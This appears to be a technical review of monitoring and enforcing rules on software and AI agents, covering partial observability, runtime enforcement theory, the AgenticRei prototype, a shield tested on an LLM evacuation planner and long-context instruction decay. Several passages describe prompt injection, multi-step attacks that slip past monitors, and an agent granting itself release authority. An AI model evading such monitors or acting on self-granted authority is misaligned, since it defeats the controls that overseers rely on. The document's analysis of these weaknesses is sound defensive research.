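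Alechina and colleagues prove that the closest approximation of this kind detects every violation that any other detects. Finding it can take time exponential in the size of the laws.

Suppose we apply their method to the recorder that misses 10% of events, and the monitor can check only whether an event appears in the record. Law A becomes "no deletion may appear in the record", which still catches 45 of the 50 violations. Law B has to allow every case in which the agent might have logged the access. Since any entry could be missing from the record, the new law allows all cases and nobody can violate it. A monitor that must never make a false accusation therefore catches none of the 50 entries the agent failed to log. To catch any, it needs further information, such as whether the recorder was working at the time.

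### Reconstructing unseen actions

A monitor can sometimes infer actions it didn't observe. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) illustrates this with three robots that move between six offices. A robot must not enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

At the start, robot 1 is in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. In the first step, robot 1 moves from a to b in front of a camera, while the other two move into a unseen. Both violate the law, because robot 1 occupied a when the step began. In the next step, a camera sees robot 3 move from a to b. The monitor then reasons as follows:

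- **Robot 3** must have been in a after the first step, because it left from there. It had started in e, so it must have moved from e to a.
- **Robot 2** started in d, which has corridors only to a and e. Both offices were occupied, so either move was a violation.

Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified" because the monitor knows which action broke the law. They call robot 2's violation "discovered" because the monitor knows that a violation occurred but not which move it was. A monitor that considered only the observed moves would find neither violation.

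Two methods automate a monitor's reasoning about actions it did not see. Full reconstruction searches for every combination of unseen actions that fits the known facts before and after a step, and accepts the actions that occur in all of them. The search can take exponential time. Approximate reconstruction lists the possible actions of each unseen agent separately. If only one action is possible, the monitor accepts it, and if all the possible actions are forbidden, it reports a discovered violation. This takes time proportional to the number of possible actions multiplied by the square of the number of agents.

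Their rules for verdicts have the same asymmetry as the illustration. Even when some actions are unseen, a monitor can establish that an agent has fulfilled an obligation or violated a prohibition. It needs a complete list of actions to establish that an agent has violated an obligation or complied with a prohibition. Each agent performs exactly one action per step, so the monitor can check whether its list is complete by counting. If it knows of three actions by three robots, the list is complete and the closed-world assumption is justified for that step.

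This requirement is stricter than necessary for a duty that only one agent can fulfil. If a camera records that agent doing something else, the agent can't also have performed the required action in that step, whatever the others did. Approximate reconstruction has a similar gap. It detects a violation when all of an agent's possible actions are forbidden, but has no matching rule for when none of them is the required action.

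Criado and Such tested the approximate method in simulations with up to 250 robots and 500 offices. The table gives the share of violations that each monitor detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Observed moves only | Approximate: identified | Approximate: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Full reconstruction was feasible only for up to five robots and ten offices. With cameras in 40% of the corridors, it detected 68% of violations, compared with 32% from observed moves alone. The approximate method detected 67% and another 5%.

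The robots were subject to a single prohibition, but a further set of simulations used randomly generated actions, obligations and prohibitions. In the larger simulations, when monitors observed 40% of actions, approximate reconstruction raised the share of violations detected from 35% to 68%. In the small ones, approximate reconstruction detected 45% of violations and full reconstruction detected 56%, a difference that arose because actions depended on one another. The results don't separate obligations from prohibitions, so they don't show how much reconstruction helps monitors detect unmet obligations.

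In the small simulations, even a monitor that observed no ordinary actions detected 20% of violations. This was possible because agents with no available action performed a "do nothing" action, which monitors could always see. When every agent did nothing, the record was complete, so the monitor could conclude that nobody had performed the required actions.

Reconstruction also needs a closed-world assumption about what can happen, rather than what did. Criado and Such assume that only the agents' actions change the state and that the monitor knows all the possible actions. If a technician can carry a robot to another office, the argument about robot 3 fails. Similarly, if a user record exists on Monday but is gone by Tuesday, the monitor can conclude that an agent deleted it only if a disk failure couldn't have erased it. Criado's later paper, *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent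 Systems* (2018), covers monitors that lack the resources to observe everything and have to choose what to watch.

### Events that need interpretation

A storage system can record a deletion, but a person or program has to read what a clerk wrote to classify it as rude or as a warning. Unlike the recorder in the illustration, a classifier can easily report events that never happened, which changes the comparison between prohibitions and obligations.

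The asymmetry between prohibitions and obligations disappears when a classifier misses events and falsely detects them at the same rate. Suppose one law forbids clerks to be rude and another requires them to warn customers about a fee. For each law there are 1,000 conversations, again with 50 violations, and a classifier that misses 10% of the events it looks for and falsely detects one in 10% of the conversations without any. Under the ban, it correctly flags 45 violations and wrongly flags 95 polite clerks. Under the duty to warn, it also flags 45 violations, missing the five where it falsely detects a warning, and wrongly flags 95 clerks whose warnings it missed.

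To limit false accusations, a designer should set the classifier to count a message as prohibited rudeness only in clear cases, but to accept a doubtful message as a required warning. Alechina and colleagues mention a university rule that lecturers must return feedback on time. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer could pass this check by sending a grade and three paragraphs with no useful content. The audit algorithm in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* avoids such substitutes by leaving subjective concepts in the policy without a fixed meaning.

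Language models can be used to classify events and apply the law in one step. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study with 80 generated short stories about a family at home, each with 6 to 30 events. ChatGPT-4, Mixtral and Llama 2 had to judge whether the family had violated each of ten rules. Five were prohibitions, such as not entering an occupied bathroom, and five were obligations, such as keeping vegetables in the refrigerator. Three people judged each story, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

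ChatGPT-4 matched the human verdict in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and Llama 2 in 58%. He and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82% for prohibitions and 68% for obligations, and suggest that the models' training data contained more prohibitions. But these averages appear to be mistaken, because they match the results for the individual rules only if "do not enter a couple's bedroom without knocking" counts as an obligation and "kids should be supervised inside the workshop" as a prohibition, the reverse of the paper's labels. With the labels as printed, the averages are 77% for prohibitions and 73% for obligations.

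| Model | Prohibitions, as reported | Obligations, as reported | Prohibitions, recalculated | Obligations, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 90.25% | 82.5% | 90.75% | 82% |
| Mixtral | 87.25% | 73.75% | 87% | 74% |
| Llama 2 | 68.5% | 47.75% | 53.25% | 63% |

The gap remains for the two better models but reverses for Llama 2. With only five rules of each kind, a single hard rule has a large effect on the average. The refrigerator rule was the hardest for ChatGPT-4, at 62.5%, and without it the model's average for obligations would be about 87%.

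Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many violations the models missed. ChatGPT-4 disagreed with the human judges on only 4% of the cases without a violation, but missed 51% of the violations. He and colleagues counted the answer "cannot be determined" as "no violation", which may have increased the number of missed violations.

The study did not test how models handle gaps in a record. Because the models tended to invent events, He and colleagues told them in the prompt that any event a story didn't mention had not occurred. All three models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

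## Stopping forbidden events and securing required ones

Software between an agent and the storage system can enforce Law A by refusing the delete command. It can't enforce Law B this way, because an agent that fails to log an access issues no command to refuse. The software can remind the agent before the 60 seconds are up, alert a person afterwards, or write the log entry itself, which is the only option that guarantees the entry appears in time.

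### What halting an agent can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which laws a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a step that would break the law. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a mechanism has three limits:

- It sees only one history, so it can't enforce a law that compares this history with others that might have happened. Some laws against leaking information are of this kind.
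- It can't rely on future events. If a history breaks the law now but a later event could put it right, the mechanism must still halt the program, which might otherwise stop before that event.
- It must reject a bad history after finitely many steps.

Schneider concludes that halting can enforce at most safety properties, which are laws whose violations always occur by some definite point in a history. Law A is a safety property, but "the agent eventually logs the access" is not. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A mechanism can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

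Law B is a safety property, but halting can't enforce it either, because time passes even when a program has stopped. Schneider notes that a limit counted in program steps would be enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps. Such a limit would not help an auditor, because an agent halted at step 59 would never exceed a limit of 60 steps, and the access would stay unlogged.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), add time limits to the theory by separating events that a mechanism can control from those it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. They compare two laws:

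- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units.

To enforce the ban on logins, the mechanism counts ticks after a failure and blocks logins until enough have passed. A history with three ticks after a request and no delivery still complies with the duty to deliver, so the mechanism has to accept it. A fourth tick would break the law, and the mechanism can't prevent a tick. Both laws are safety properties, but only the ban on logins is broken by an event that the mechanism can block. Roughly, halting can enforce a law only if every violation happens at an event that the mechanism controls.

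A mechanism could still prevent all violations of Law B by blocking every reading of the dataset, since the duty to log would then never arise. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter law also enforces the original one, and that the strictest law permits nothing. The theory therefore requires a mechanism to be both sound, meaning that it prevents every history that breaks the law, and transparent, meaning that it leaves histories that comply unchanged. Blocking every reading is sound but not transparent.

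### Suppressing and causing events

Jay Ligatti and others proposed more powerful mechanisms called edit automata, which can suppress individual events and insert new ones. According to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), edit automata can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017) describes one for an app that must release a media player before it stops. If the app tries to stop without releasing the player, the automaton intercepts the call, inserts the release and then lets the app stop.

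This works because the deadline is an event that the automaton can hold back. Law B's deadline is a clock tick, so the mechanism has to act before the tick, without a command from the agent.

In *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), Hublet, Basin and Krstić treat suppressing events and causing them as separate powers. In their example, an enforcer controlling a set of doors can suppress the opening of a door and cause a door to close, but it can only observe people knocking. It can therefore enforce a ban on opening a door and a duty to close one, but not a duty to open a door or a ban on knocking, even though the ban on knocking is a safety property.

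They consider laws that an enforcer can judge at each moment without knowing the future. They prove that such a law is enforceable exactly when it has an equivalent form in which every violation involves either an event the enforcer can suppress or the absence of an event it can cause. No program can decide for every law in their logic whether such a form exists, but a designer can write laws in that form from the start.

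The 2022 enforcer acts only in response to events. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), let it also act just before a clock tick. One of their laws, based on European data protection rules, requires a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. The enforcer records the request and, if the 30 days are about to run out without a deletion, orders the deletion itself.

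The enforcer must finish between two ticks, so the interval between ticks must exceed the sum of four worst-case times: the system's own processing, a message in each direction and the enforcer's computation. If these took 5, 10, 10 and 20 milliseconds, the ticks would have to be more than 45 milliseconds apart, which would not prevent the tool from enforcing a limit of 60 seconds. In a case study on data protection, the tool enforced every law it could monitor, with modest overhead. In 2025, Hublet, Lima and colleagues presented EnfGuard, a faster enforcer with a richer language for laws.

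In the 2024 system, an enforcer can cause a statement to be true exactly when it can suppress the statement's negation, just as requiring an event is equivalent to forbidding its absence. But an enforcer that can block a deletion cannot necessarily perform one, and both papers assume that no event is both suppressible and causable. A company that bans deletions during an audit but must also delete records on request would need an enforcer that can both suppress and cause the same event.

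An enforcer that can cause an event may still be unable to fulfil the duty. Law B requires the agent to log its access. A designer could reasonably let an entry from the enforcer count, because it would give an auditor the same information. But if the law also required the agent to explain why it needed the data, the enforcer could not supply the explanation.

### Halting an agent that still has a duty

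Stopping a violation of one law can cause a violation of another. Suppose an agent reads the dataset at 09:10:00 and tries to delete a user record 30 seconds later. The table compares halting the agent with refusing only the deletion.

| Time | The mechanism halts the agent | The mechanism refuses only the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10:30 | the agent stops | the agent continues |
| 09:10:45 | nothing happens | the agent logs its access |
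| 09:11:00 | Law B is violated | Law B is already fulfilled |

Several halting mechanisms can safely run side by side. Schneider shows that ruling out more histories never breaks a law that halting can enforce, so a mechanism for one such law can't cause a violation of another. Law B falls outside this guarantee because a clock tick can break it after the agent has stopped.

Refusing a single action is therefore usually better than halting the agent. If someone has to halt it, for instance because an attacker has taken control of it, the system should first list the agent's open duties and either perform them or pass them to someone else.

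Sometimes every available action breaks a law, as when one law forbids a deletion that another requires immediately. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) describes a supervisor for agents that learn from rewards and punishments. In each state, the supervisor removes law-breaking actions from the agent's options. If no action complies, it offers a lesser evil.

### Attaching duties to permissions

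Joshi and colleagues built a prototype called AgenticRei that refuses forbidden actions and tracks required ones. It handles each action in three steps:

1. **Extract.** The software intercepts a call to a tool or a message to another agent. It reduces this to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects, and discards credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** A policy engine finds the relevant rules. It permits the action, prohibits it, or denies it by default if no rule permits it. If the engine permits the action, it also returns any obligation attached to the permission.
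3. **Apply.** A permitted action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives a message about the policy violation.

The language model has no part in the decision, so an attacker who tricks the model into attempting a deletion still gets a refusal.

In one example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the chief information security officer. AgenticRei registers this duty with a deadline before it returns the result of the installation, and adds a reminder to that result. If the agent misses the deadline, the system escalates the matter. For Law B, this would mean an alert at 09:11:00, after the violation has happened. A designer could set an internal deadline of 45 seconds to leave time for another program to write the entry.

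A policy can also waive a duty. In a banking example, a payments agent must report a large transaction to the authorities within 15 days, unless the customer belongs to an exempt class.

AgenticRei denies an action if the policy engine fails or takes too long. This default is safe for prohibitions but can cause violations of obligations. Logging an access is itself an action that needs permission, so if the engine fails when the agent tries to log, the agent may miss its deadline through no fault of its own. The policy writer also has to permit logging explicitly, or the system will block the logging that Law B requires.

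In preliminary measurements on one machine, a complete decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The rule query took less than one millisecond, and communication between programs took most of the rest. These measurements don't show whether agents act on the reminders. The prototype only simulates credential checks, and its integration with production agent software is unfinished. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype needs a better way to establish that an agent has fulfilled a duty. They propose signed receipts, such as one from the security officer's system confirming the notification.

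Joshi and colleagues' claim that existing policy languages lack obligations is too broad. Their abstract lists XACML, a standard language for access rules, among the systems that handle only permissions and prohibitions. But XACML has an element called an obligation, as they concede in their discussion of related work. They describe it as a note to the component that enforces access decisions, with no support for tracking the duty afterwards. They could defend the narrower claim that XACML doesn't track whether a duty is fulfilled, waived or past its deadline. An XACML obligation might even be enough for Law B, because the enforcing component could write the log entry when it grants access.

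### A test in simulated missions

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested prevention on a simulated agent that plans military medical evacuations. Many of the violations they study involve several steps. For example, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, adds a mention of ammunition to the free text of the cargo list, and sends the aircraft across the front line. To stop the crossing, a monitor has to record the marking, read the free text and track the aircraft's location.

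Kekatos and colleagues' monitor, which they call a shield, tries each action on a copy of the simulated world. It checks locations, the order and timing of events, and the content of texts, and allows the real action only if the result is acceptable. At its strictest setting, the shield stopped all nine attacks and allowed all nine harmless sequences. A simpler monitor that judged each action without memory missed six attacks and refused three harmless sequences. The researchers designed the attacks against their own rules, so these results may overstate how well the shield works.

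The main experiment consisted of 400 episodes with a scripted planner that searches for the fastest evacuation and has no information about the rules for releasing casualty records. A separate, much smaller test used a language model, Llama 3.2 3B. In half of its episodes, the researchers injected a malicious instruction.

| Planner | Episodes per condition | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
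|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 400 | 77% | 0% |
| Language model, injected instruction | 12 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Language model, no injected instruction | 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The scripted planner delivered the record in every episode without the shield and in 85% of episodes with it. The shield blocked at least one action in 308 episodes, and in 248 of these (80.5%) the planner still made a compliant delivery. It abandoned the other 60 because it could not reach a compliant facility.

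The scripted planner thus recovered whenever recovery was possible, so the 80.5% figure mainly reflects how often the simulated missions offered a lawful alternative. The planner also had fixed instructions for responding to a refusal, which were to try the next facility if the location was wrong and to request any missing authorisation. A language model might respond less effectively. In the small test, the shield refused an average of 4.6 actions per episode even without an injected instruction.

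The experiment also provides little evidence about obligations, because the shield can't express a duty to do something in the future. The evacuation policy requires agents to evacuate urgent casualties within an hour. The shield implements this by letting an aircraft launch for an urgent casualty only if the casualty report is less than about an hour old. An agent that never launches breaks no rule, and the shield blocks a launch that comes too late. A late evacuation is presumably better than none, so this implementation can defeat the purpose of the duty.

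Kekatos and colleagues also found ways round their own shield. Three tools could place a record in a forbidden location without triggering the location check, so the researchers added the check to these tools and created a test that tries to misuse every tool that can place a record. The agent could also grant itself the authority it needed to release a record, so now only an authorisation from someone else counts.

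### How language models follow the two kinds of instruction

Many designers write prohibitions and obligations into a language model's instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) finds that as a conversation grows longer, models increasingly break "do not" instructions but keep following "always do" instructions.

The experiment used eight rules about format and style, chosen to avoid overlap with the models' safety training. Three were obligations to begin every response with a status label, end it with an audit tag, and include a particular incident number. The other five were prohibitions on things the model does by default. A program checked the responses by matching text, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement. Both kinds included easy and hard rules, so if a model follows a hard obligation but breaks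 a hard prohibition, difficulty alone can't explain the difference.

The paper counts a trial as showing the effect if the response meets all three obligations and breaks at least one of the five prohibitions. It calls this a conservative test, but having more prohibitions than obligations biases it towards finding the effect. If every rule failed independently in 10% of responses, about 30% of trials would meet the criterion, while only 16% would show the reverse, with all five prohibitions kept and at least one obligation broken. Comparing the failure rates of individual rules avoids this problem.

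The difference may arise because a model's earlier responses contain the required labels and tags, which serve as reminders, while obeying a prohibition leaves no visible example to copy. The finding is about formatting rules, though, and may not extend to actions such as deleting records. If it does, an agent could still log every access after it has stopped obeying the ban on deletions, and the log would give no warning. Law A therefore needs a block outside the model, which can easily refuse the command. Law B can rely more on the model's instructions, with a timer to catch the entries the model misses.
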